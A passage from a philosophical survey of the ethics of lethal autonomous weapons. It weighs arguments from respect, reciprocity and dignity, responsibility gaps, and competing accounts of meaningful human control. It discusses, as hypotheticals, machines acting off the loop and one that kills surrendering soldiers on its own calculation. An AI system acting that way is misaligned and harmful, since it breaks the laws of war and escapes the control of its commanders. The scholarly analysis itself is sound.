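How much this matters depends on what we require of soldiers. Machines, which have no reasons of their own, meet a requirement never to kill for bad reasons but fail a requirement always to kill for good ones. A frightened conscript who fires because his sergeant is watching also fails the stricter requirement, and an army that enforced it would have to dismiss many of its infantry. We also don't ask whether a rifle has the right reasons, because we ask that of the person holding it. So the second premise applies to machines only if an autonomous weapon is more like the sociopath than like his rifle.

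Madock tries to refute both this argument and Sparrow's argument from respect with one thought experiment. He imagines two countries that agree to settle their quarrel by having machines fight in an area without people, and to accept the result. Nobody dies, so this war is obviously permissible. But the machines still show no respect and act for no reasons, so both arguments forbid it. Madock concludes that both are mistaken.

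The refutation doesn't work. Nagel's principle governs how we treat people, so it doesn't apply when one machine destroys another. Purves and colleagues object to machines that kill, not to machines fighting as such. But the thought experiment does show the limits of these objections. If the tanks in Tank-search had no crews and nobody was near them, neither argument would give us a reason to object.

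### An agreement between soldiers

A defender of the right-reasons argument could say that a soldier needs only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. Skerker and colleagues take this view, and they explain why the capacity matters by asking how soldiers lose their immunity.

They start from the *moral equality of combatants*, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill and liability to attack. They compare soldiers with police officers. An officer who properly arrests an innocent suspect does not wrong him, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions. We can think of the suspect as having given up his claim against lawful arrest so that the police can protect everybody. The duty extends to foreign institutions, which is why a tourist has to obey the local police.

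On this account, each soldier in a war gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and they do the same for him. This exchange involves no formal agreement, and it lets both armies protect their own people. The soldier keeps his claim against everyone else, including enemy soldiers who break the rules. If he gave up his right to life altogether, any passer-by would be allowed to kill him.

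The objection to autonomous weapons follows in five steps:

1. An enemy soldier may kill a combatant because the combatant has given up, in that soldier's favour, his claim not to be attacked.
2. We can give up such a claim only in favour of someone who can bear duties in return, and this requires an appreciation of the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot appreciate the value of life, because it has no life of its own to lose and no plans that matter to it.
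4. A soldier cannot pass on his permission to kill to something that could not have received it directly.
5. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon violates the rights of the combatants it kills.

To support the fourth step, Skerker and colleagues point out that a business executive cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter, and that an accountant who may look at a client's papers may not send them to another firm. They argue that, on the same principle, an army would wrong its enemies by attacking them with trained dogs or with children. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he does not wrong them, because he can think about what he is doing and targets them himself.

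This account explains more than the other two. It doesn't require soldiers to have good motives, and it explains why accuracy doesn't answer the objection. If the victim never permitted a machine to attack him, it doesn't matter that the machine attacks only people like him.

An anonymous referee argued to Skerker and colleagues that nobody breaks the agreement by using either a simple weapon or a sophisticated one. A simple weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so its user has not handed the killing over to anything. A weapon sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their claims to it.

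One reply is that a machine could follow the rules as well as a soldier without understanding them. Some soldiers break the rules because they misread the facts, for instance by taking a camera for a gun. Others know what they ought to do but react too slowly or miss, and others make a bad moral judgement. A machine could make up for having no moral judgement by making far fewer mistakes of the first two kinds. So a machine could be very good at following the rules and still not be an agent.

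That seems correct, but it doesn't show that such a machine has stopped being a tool. Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple weapon is a tool. If better sensors and software turn it into something that violates its victims' rights, an army could avoid the violation by using a cruder weapon. On this view, a tank crew would have a complaint about a munition that checks for signs of surrender before attacking but not about one that attacks any large warm object, and it is hard to imagine the crew agreeing.

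The accountant example is also less helpful than it seems. She isn't allowed to send the client's papers to another firm, but surely she can run them through accounting software, which can't bear duties any more than an autonomous weapon can. The client gave her permission, and she uses the software to do the work. Soldiers might likewise give each other permission to attack with autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues justify the present rules partly by how they benefit soldiers on both sides. If autonomous weapons killed sixty instead of a hundred, both sides might have good reason to agree to their use.

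Conscripts are a further problem. Skerker and colleagues limit their account to volunteers and say that conscripts need a more complicated argument, which they leave out. They hold that a wounded volunteer can't reasonably resent the enemy soldier who shot him, because he entered the arrangement freely. A man whom the police took off the street and sent to the front did not. If the agreement depends on free entry, he never gave up his claim, so a human soldier who kills him violates his rights just as much as a machine does. The objection then gives no special reason against using a machine to kill him. Alternatively, he might give up his claim because everyone has a duty to support just institutions. But that would bring him into the agreement whether or not he entered freely, so we would need some other explanation of why he shouldn't resent being shot.

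The argument is also of little use to those who reject the moral equality of combatants and tie liability to responsibility for an unjust threat. On their view, unjust invaders wrong the defenders they kill, whatever weapons they use. The invaders lose their own rights through their conduct, without having to agree to it or give those rights up to anyone in particular. Similarly, if a householder's dog stops a burglar who is about to murder the householder, the burglar can't object that he never agreed to let a dog attack him.

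Skerker and colleagues don't expect to convince people who reject the doctrine. They offer the account mainly to explain why so many people find killing by machine repugnant. That explanation doesn't justify the repugnance, since people who believe in the doctrine would feel it even if the doctrine were false. One of the three admits that he doesn't find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

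In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, Brand (2023) tries to justify a ban without relying on the agreement. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he argues that a duty binds people only if they could exchange places and make the same claims on each other. A civilian can demand that a soldier spare him, but he has to accept that the soldier could demand the same if their positions were reversed. Brand argues that a machine could never exchange places with a human, because it has no concern about dying. He concludes that the ban should be permanent, however good the technology becomes.

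Conscripts can exchange places with their enemies as well as volunteers can. The commander who launches the weapon can too, if he is the attacker, because he is as mortal as the people it kills and could easily be attacked with such a weapon himself.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they have neither morality nor mortality. Brand reports that the philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argues that machines cannot take the place of human combatants, because they cannot appreciate the intrinsic value of a human being or give reasons for what they do.

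We can set out the argument from dignity like this:

1. Combatants keep their dignity even when they are liable to attack, and it limits how others may kill them.
2. A choice about who lives and who dies respects people's dignity only if whoever makes it appreciates the value of life.
3. An autonomous weapon makes such choices without appreciating the value of anything.
4. So killing people with an autonomous weapon violates their dignity, however many lives it saves.

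Leveringhaus replies that critics conflate two choices. Humans alone make the *macro-choice* to program an autonomous weapon to attack enemy combatants. The weapon then makes a *micro-choice* when it strikes one combatant and not the two beside him. Only the micro-choice could violate the victim's dignity in the way critics have in mind, and Leveringhaus doubts that it does. When a mortar crew shells an enemy position, nobody may know why the shell killed one man and missed his neighbour. He died because he was a combatant who happened to be where the shell landed. If the shell did not violate his dignity, it is unclear why the autonomous weapon's micro-choice would.

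Critics can answer that the mortar crew are mortal and know what it means to kill. Leveringhaus thinks this answer depends on an old disagreement about what makes killing permissible. On one view, which goes back to Aquinas, the killer's state of mind matters. On the other, only the victim's liability to attack matters, so the crew's state of mind doesn't affect whether they may fire. He also doubts that the pilots who bombed Serbia from 15,000 feet had the value of human life foremost in mind. Skerker and colleagues could reply that the pilots were at least capable of thinking about it.

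In another argument, which Skerker and colleagues mention in a note, Asaro holds that people write laws for other people to interpret, and that due process is essentially a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. This is persuasive about courts but less so about battlefields, where the target of a human sniper gets no hearing either.

Dignity might instead limit the means that soldiers use. The law bans blinding lasers even against combatants, so we evidently think some things should never be done to an enemy soldier. Leveringhaus agrees that an autonomous flamethrower would be repugnant, but because it is a flamethrower rather than because it is autonomous. A soldier hit by an ordinary explosive charge suffers the same injuries whether a person or a machine selected him. He concludes that either all these accepted ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support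 pacifism, or none of them do.

This overlooks that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mortar shell, selects among the men in the trench. Suppose a weapon's software has learned to select slow-moving targets and so kills the one man who limps. A shell might have killed him too, but not because of his limp. He seems to have a complaint against the weapon that he wouldn't have against the shell. However, he would have the same complaint against a sniper who chose him because he was an easy shot. In both cases, the killing seems degrading because of the reason he was chosen, and an army can do something about that by finding out which features its weapon responds to.

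### A chooser without duties

Even if an autonomous weapon does choose its targets, it has no rights or duties. Normally, one person's right not to be attacked comes with other people's duty not to attack him, and they violate the right by breaching the duty. An autonomous weapon that kills a shopkeeper by mistake has breached no duty, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody has violated the shopkeeper's rights.

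An army sent the weapon, so the shopkeeper wasn't just unlucky in the way someone struck by lightning is. The philosopher Judith Thomson once defended the view that things without moral agency can violate rights. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger is under no moral constraints and so can't violate anything. Engineers might program the weapon to behave as though it had duties, as Arkin proposed, and that could well save the shopkeeper's life. But the weapon still wouldn't have any duties, so the question of whose duty was breached when the program fails would remain.

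We can assign the duty to the people who built and launched the weapon whenever we can trace the death to something they should have done differently. When we can't, we face what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The machine's lack of duties also affects which killings we can excuse. A terrified conscript who shoots a civilian in bad light may have an excuse, because few of us would have done better. A machine feels no terror, so that excuse doesn't apply to it. So the fact that we forgive some soldiers for such killings doesn't entitle an army to program its weapons to take the same risks.

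Someone who hands a choice to a machine must still answer for the grounds on which it will choose, and shouldn't let it choose on grounds that he couldn't rightly act on himself. Tim, the terror bomber, acts wrongly partly because he uses civilians' deaths as a means. Suppose he instead tells a machine to end the enemy's resistance as efficiently as possible, and the machine bombs a residential district. The machine has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and Tim never meant to kill civilians. If terror bombing were wrong only because of the bomber's intention, Tim would have found a way to do it innocently, which he obviously hasn't.

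Some people would go further and say that we owe it to one another never to give moral decisions to something that cannot want to do the right thing. We wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge, even if we expected all his sentences to be correct. But we do let machines sort our recycling, so whether this objection applies to targeting depends on whether picking out a tank among trees is more like sentencing a person or sorting recycling.

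### Selecting and deciding

All four arguments assume that a weapon that selects a target has decided that someone should die. The philosopher Michael Robillard, whose view Skerker and colleagues discuss, denies this. He thinks the weapon only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it, and that its designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an army could attack a retired engineer because of an aircraft she helped design thirty years ago. This is a fair objection to blaming the designers, but it doesn't rule out that the commander made the decision when he launched the weapon.

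The disagreement is partly about the word "decide". A gust of wind can decide which soldier a mortar shell kills, in the sense of settling it. A munition that matches profiles does more, because it compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile. The four arguments are about deciding in a third sense, which is weighing the reasons for and against killing a particular person and judging that this person may be killed. Weapons that match profiles do not make such judgements, even badly, so if an attack involves one, a person made it.

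In Tank-search, the commander judged it permissible to attack the crew of any tank in a certain area during a certain hour, because of what they were doing there. That is close to what Nagel asks for. In Person-search, the commander knows too little about the people his weapon will find over the next two days to have made any such judgement about them. The arguments from respect and dignity give us a reason to object to Person-search, because no person judged whether it was permissible to kill the victims. This reason would hold even if we were sure that the weapon was only a tool.

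The same reason counts against some artillery fire. Skerker and colleagues read Nagel as saying that an attacker respects someone by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnic group or his presence in an area. A shell kills whoever is in the area. The munition in Tank-search is aimed at tank crews, so by this measure it does better than the shell.

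Brand considers the objection that his argument would also ban long-range artillery and cruise missiles. He cites research suggesting that such weapons are not the main reason why wars have become less deadly, and infers that giving them up would not make war more destructive. That may be so, but it shows only that a ban would be tolerable, not whether using these weapons is more or less respectful than using autonomous ones. A crew that shells a trench because an observer has seen soldiers in it is acting on a judgement about the people there, but a crew that shells a village because its coordinates were on an old list may not be, even though everyone involved is human.

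## Whether someone must be answerable for each death

When a crew shells a village because its coordinates were on an outdated target list, we can at least ask who should have corrected the list. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argues that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon wrongly killed someone, we might find nobody to hold to account. A wrongful death for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible would be a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias had used in 2004.

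Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps its software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that killing them would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should charge instead, and his argument runs roughly like this:

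1. An army may use a way of killing only if we can normally hold someone responsible, and fairly, for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander is not responsible, because his orders do not determine what such a weapon chooses to attack.
4. The machine is not responsible, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
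5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So using such a weapon is unjust.

The word "normally" allows for exceptions, since Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths in war. He objects to weapons that would make such deaths typical. On the fourth premise, he thinks a machine that could suffer in the right way would be a person. We would have to mourn its death as we would a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still risk a person's life.

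The argument also covers fewer weapons than people often think. Sparrow says the autonomous weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and his examples of those autonomous weapons include a munition that found tanks by their sound. His argument therefore probably doesn't cover tank-search.

### The delirious gunner

Sparrow supports his first premise partly by appealing to respect for the enemy. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened, and that war crimes cannot be prosecuted if nobody is responsible for them.

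But whether soldiers may kill someone seems to depend on whether he is liable to attack, not on whether they can be held responsible afterwards. Suppose a gunner destroys an enemy tank while delirious with fever. He isn't responsible for what he did, but it is hard to think of a complaint the tank's crew would have against him but not against a healthy gunner.

An army would do wrong by regularly sending delirious gunners into battle, because they would eventually shoot someone who was not liable to be killed. This suggests that responsibility matters mainly because of mistakes and crimes. Skerker and colleagues report an argument, made by two of them, that if an autonomous weapon never made a mistake, it would be hard to explain why it mattered that nobody would be accountable for one. That seems right. A widow whose husband died in a lawful attack may still want an explanation, but the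 commander who ordered the attack can give her one.

No real weapon is free of mistakes, so a weaker version of the premise still holds. People who expect to answer for wrongful deaths have a reason to prevent them. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* reports the philosopher Peter Asaro's worry that states will blame a malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) lists as an advantage of the weapons that fewer young soldiers would carry the burden of culpability. That is a benefit if fewer soldiers do wrong, but not if the same wrongs occur and we can't trace them to anyone.

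The weaker premise doesn't support an absolute ban. If a weapon killed far fewer civilians but made some of the deaths harder to trace, we would have to compare the two effects.

### What a commander can answer for

Sparrow concedes that if the makers warn an army that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to the people who send it into battle anyway. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for choices that he didn't control. He argues that blaming the commander, as we do when artillery shells land in the wrong place, treats a "smart" weapon as merely an unreliable one. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough independence to escape his commander's control but not enough understanding to bear responsibility himself.

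Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. They accept that children can create real responsibility gaps. In 1993 two ten-year-olds murdered the British toddler James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they committed, because he knew they would probably kill. They add that the same reasoning applies when the purpose is innocent, since it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and let him drive alone.

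A commander who launches an autonomous weapon deliberately creates a danger. Himmelreich (2019) argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether these weapons inflict harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues more simply that the commander could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that it might make errors. He controls whether anyone faces that risk, even though he doesn't control which target the weapon selects.

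Unpredictability therefore tends to add to the commander's blame, because it is reckless to launch a weapon near people with no idea what it will do. If he has a good idea, he can answer for what it does in much the same way as an artillery officer. Armies already work like this to some extent, since, as *Meaningful Human Command* points out, they assign responsibility through command and not through direct control. The parallel is imperfect because when a private commits a murder that his colonel could not have foreseen, we can still blame the private, but a machine's commander has no one below him to blame.

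Criminal law may leave no one to convict for a death even when someone is morally responsible for it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that a machine cannot form criminal intent, and that a court may be unable to convict the commander if he had no warning of the harm. The state remains legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This is a sensible policy, but declaring that some human is responsible doesn't show that any particular human deserves blame.

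The remaining case is less unusual than Sparrow's. A commander launches a well-tested weapon for a good reason, the risk to civilians is small, and a civilian dies anyway.

### Bridges, drugs and failure rates

Simpson and Müller handle this case by treating autonomous weapons like other engineered products. When a bridge is built, a public authority decides how reliable it must be, the engineer must build it to that standard, and drivers must keep to the posted weight limit. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, he is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and so probably is the inspector. But if a flood expected once in 300 years brings the bridge down, and making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere, people may die without anyone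 being at fault.

With weapons, the authority would set an acceptable rate of wrongful deaths. Engineers would be to blame for deaths caused by their failure to meet that rate, and commanders for deaths caused by their use of the weapon outside its approved conditions. The authority would be to blame if it failed to regulate the weapon at all. As an illustration, Simpson and Müller suggest that the rate might permit an attack on one civilian for every hundred combatants. Nobody would be to blame for deaths within the acceptable rate. The victims would still have had a right not to be attacked, but the attacker would have acted permissibly in overriding it.

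Someone can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Simpson and Müller say that a company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate and yet owe those patients compensation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes several things that can be missing after a harm: someone to blame, someone who can explain the decision, a public body that answers to citizens, and someone who was able and motivated to prevent the harm. Under Simpson and Müller's proposal, only someone to blame is missing.

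It would be monstrous if an army could excuse any number of deaths by choosing a generous rate, so they set two conditions. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than human troops would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They defend these conditions against the charge that an army with such weapons unfairly shifts danger from its soldiers to foreign civilians. Imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so that about 40 of them will die. A government could respond in several ways:

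| Policy | Risk that each person then faces | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the sake of the others. Protecting half the population completely is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can have a similar effect, removing the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reducing it for enemy civilians. An equal reduction would be fairer, but they think the technology doesn't make one possible.

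One defence of the weapons is that they are like a dam that might burst but makes a valley safer from floods. This comparison depends on where the original risk came from. Floods are natural, but the attacking army creates the danger that its new weapons reduce. A man who has been throwing bricks over a wall can't justify throwing pebbles by saying that his neighbours are now safer. So the defence applies only to attacks that would have been justified with human troops, not to extra attacks that cheap weapons encourage.

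It is also hard in practice to know whether a death falls within the accepted rate. One civilian death doesn't show whether a weapon is as safe as it should be, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a drug is. Suppose the authority accepts one mistaken strike in a hundred. A weapon that exactly met this standard would average three mistakes in 300 strikes, but about one time in twelve it would make six or more. Somebody therefore has to count the mistakes over many strikes, and if the army both sets the rate and does the counting, the comparison with an independent bridge inspector no longer holds.

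### Responsibility that people share

Some gaps in responsibility appear only because we look for a single culprit. Miller (2025) describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report using drone video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each intentionally does his part to further an end they all share. On Miller's account, each is responsible for his own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. This *collective responsibility* belongs to the people involved, not to a group mind.

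Miller applies the same idea to autonomous weapons. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

Miller also uses *institutional responsibility*, which people have because of the jobs they hold. An army can create new duties, for example by making a named officer responsible for checking a weapon's target profile, so that we know whom to blame if the check isn't done. He would consider making a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier punishment for commanders and some punishment for people who merely failed to report what others had done.

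Sharing out responsibility for a decision is a good answer to the complaint that too many people are involved. It helps less when everyone has done their job properly, because sharing out responsibility doesn't make the decision wrong.

Even after dealing with the gap, Miller wants to prohibit off-the-loop weapons. He argues that the rules of war require moral judgement, which machines lack, so a morally responsible human must keep control. He also finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon that nobody can override. Sparrow's article gives two reasons: enemies can jam the radio link, and some fighting may become too fast for people.

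Miller would allow weapons on the loop in three situations:

- The people supervising have enough time and information to judge whether to stop each attack.
- So many attackers arrive that people can't judge each one separately, but they can stop the whole engagement. His example is a warship defending itself against a squadron of aircraft where there are no civilians.
- A single attacker, such as a suicide bomber with a massively destructive bomb, threatens a city, and there is no time for an informed decision to override. Miller calls this a dilemma and says only that using the weapon could be justified.

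The last situation is hard to reconcile with Miller's prohibition. Someone can press the override button, but he can't know whether he should. If using the weapon is justified, it must be justified by what the commanders knew when they deployed it and how much was at stake. Those considerations could also justify using a weapon without an override button. Miller has a case for preferring a working override wherever one is feasible, but his account of responsibility doesn't show that every weapon off the loop is wrong.

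### Blaming whoever is nearest

An override that can't work may also put blame on someone who doesn't deserve it. In 2018 an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a cyclist, and the car killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the case to illustrate what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the human nearest to an accident may absorb the blame for the failure of a much larger system.

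Blaming someone too easily is the opposite problem from a responsibility gap, where we can't find anyone to blame. Both can happen in one case, since an institution embarrassed by a death that is nobody's fault has a motive to find a culprit. Sparrow warned that armies could avoid the gap by always blaming the commanding officer, but that they would then sometimes punish him for what he could not control.

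People may not readily blame those who limited an operator's choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw an AI system that left them with six, four, two or only one possible intervention. Their judgements of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options. Yet when an operator has only one option, whoever built the system has largely made the choice for him.

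Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. One advantage is that responsibility would fall on a general rather than a sergeant, and a general who had accepted it would probably take more interest in how the machines were tested. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make him guilty. If he did everything he should have, he can still resign, explain and apologise, but it would be unjust to punish him as a criminal.

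### The bulldozer

Suppose the munition in Tank-search destroys a civilian bulldozer and kills its driver. In trials, the maker had found that the software sometimes mistakes tracked construction vehicles for tanks, and the manual includes this finding. The evening before the launch, a patrol saw the bulldozer clearing a road in the search area and recorded it in a log that the commander's staff don't normally read. The commander asked whether any civilians were in the area, and his staff said no. A sergeant then pressed the launch button.

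| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The software confuses some machines with tanks | Improve it, or warn the army, as they did |
| Approving officials | The same, from the trials | Forbid its use near construction work |
| Patrol | A bulldozer was in the area | Tell the people who plan attacks |
| Commander's staff | Their own reports showed no civilians | Read the patrol's log |
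| Commander | The software's weakness and his staff's answer | Ask specifically about construction machines, or wait |
| Sergeant | The order and the coordinates | Refuse, though he had no particular reason to |

There is no responsibility gap here. If reading the log was part of the staff's job, they were negligent. If it was nobody's job, whoever organised the reporting is at fault, much as the trouble at Minab began with an analyst's record in a separate system. The officials were careless if they approved the weapon without restricting it. The commander did ask, but since he knew what the software confused with tanks, he should have asked a more specific question. The sergeant deserves the least blame, despite being the last person who could have prevented the death.

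In a different version of the case, the officials had banned the weapon near construction work, no patrol had seen a bulldozer, and a drone had watched the area until launch. Ten minutes later, the driver came over a hill to fetch his machine from a shed that nobody had reason to search. If the attack was important enough to justify the small remaining risk, it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. Nobody is then to blame for his death, just as nobody would be if a carefully aimed artillery shell had killed him.

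The commander still has to explain the attack, and the army should compensate the family. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a detailed record can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account. If the munition transmits what it detects, it may provide such a record, which might clear the commander in this case.

Suppose finally that the munition had an override, but the sergeant had four seconds to use it and his screen showed only a symbol labelled "tank". An inquiry could truthfully report that he failed to stop the attack, but he had no way of knowing that he should. The override would have provided someone to blame for the driver's death without giving the driver any protection.

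The army learns something from the destruction of the first bulldozer. If another munition destroys another bulldozer a month later because nobody changed the software or the orders for using the munition, the people who could have changed them are to blame for the second driver's death, even if nobody was to blame for the first.

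## Human control exercised before an attack

In the last version of the bulldozer case, the sergeant's override did not help the driver. The commander had far more power to protect him before the launch, by choosing another hour or area, or by not launching at all. If people protect civilians mainly through what they decide beforehand, someone who sets a weapon's limits carefully and steps away may be involved enough.

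*Meaningful human control* is the usual name for the demand that humans understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to direct its use of force and answer for it. Hardly anyone rejects the demand in that form, but people disagree about when a human has to exercise the control and over what.

### From individual attacks to informed decisions

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He asked for this control "over individual attacks". According to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Article 36 wanted the people planning an attack to have adequate information about the area, the target and the likely effects. It also wanted a person to take a positive step to start the attack, and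 those responsible to be accountable for the outcome.

Moyes later explained the thinking behind the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper written with the political scientist Heather Roff. The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what he is doing, has no real control. These premises rule out two extremes but do not settle many cases in between, including Tank-search.

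In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, took the strict view that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, and have a way to call it off quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If meaningful control has hardly ever existed in war, autonomous weapons are not new in lacking it.

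Horowitz and Scharre propose three components instead:

- The people using a weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and the army has trained its operators properly.

None of these requires anyone to watch the strike. On this view, a pilot controls a missile if he knows how it will behave and where it is likely to fail, even if he can't call it back after launch.

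Horowitz and Scharre also say that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armies now use without controversy. That is good advice for diplomats, but uncontroversial use isn't necessarily just, since armies have long accepted some things that they shouldn't have. Their second component also leaves open the hardest question, which is how specific a commander's judgement about each target has to be. How much he must know to act lawfully depends on the answer.

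### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt a theory from the philosophy of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A severe agoraphobic may see every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour and still be unable to do it, so the process that keeps him indoors doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's, so the process isn't his own.

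Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process that leads to its user's actions. They give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- *Tracing*: what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold him responsible for them.

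Tracking requires more than getting the right result. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, the system must be one that would hold back if children were there and would not hold back on that ground if they weren't, across a good range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, it had learned to look for snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

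"The system" here includes the people and procedures around the weapon, which makes the test easier for Tank-search to pass. The munition can't recognise a child, but if a report of children would have led the commander to cancel the launch, the system responds to that reason until the launch. For the next hour it responds only to what the munition's sensors can detect. Whether that is enough depends on how likely another reason not to attack is to arise, such as a bulldozer coming over the hill or a crew trying to surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that humans have meaningful control over weapons that attack unsupervised in an "unstructured environment". An area that civilians have left may be structured enough for Tank-search to pass.

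The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander expects to take the blame but doesn't know the weaknesses. Together they have both kinds of understanding, but no one person does, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control. The commander in Tank-search meets the condition if he knows that the munition can mistake a bulldozer for a tank and accepts that he will have to answer for such a mistake.

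The lawyer Mark Roorda thinks that NATO's planning procedures, properly followed, already provide enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that commanders will understand these weapons well enough just because the procedures require it. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider, including how well the weapon can follow the law where it would be used, whether the general's staff could switch it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

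Person-search fails the tracking condition, at least if the commander wants to kill only people who are liable to attack. Many reasons for sparing someone in a town depend on what he is doing and why, which may change several times in two days. Person-search could still pass the tracing condition, because the commander might know exactly how bad the weapon is and fully expect to be blamed. Being able to punish him would not make the people in the town any safer.

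Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what he wants. Oddly, this means that a commander who doesn't care whom he kills has more control over Person-search than one who is trying to spare civilians. This is consistent with their account, because they think meaningful control is necessary for acceptable use, not sufficient. But it means that an attack can be unjust even if someone had meaningful control over it.

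### Wood's case for setting limits

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If meaningful control required a person to direct or oversee each individual attack, it would rule out many accepted defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles or protect vehicles from incoming rockets.
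2. These systems are unobjectionable, so meaningful control cannot require this.
3. A person controls a tool if he understands it well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do and knows how to narrow the range of things it might do.
4. A commander can meet this standard before he launches an autonomous weapon.
5. So he can have meaningful control over a weapon that is off the loop.

Wood calls the stricter requirement "a ban in disguise". He adds that it could even rule out some weapons with no autonomy, such as those that scatter explosives over an area, if each explosive that lands counts as a separate attack.

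In the first two steps, Wood shows that control at the moment of attack can't be a universal requirement, but not that we can do without it in the cases that worry people most. Defensive systems mostly fire at missiles and rockets, often with no time for a person to approve each shot. A rule could allow for this and still require a person to choose the target whenever a weapon hunts people or crewed vehicles.

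The rest of the argument depends on the limits a commander can set. Wood discusses several kinds:

- *Payload and range*: a weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.
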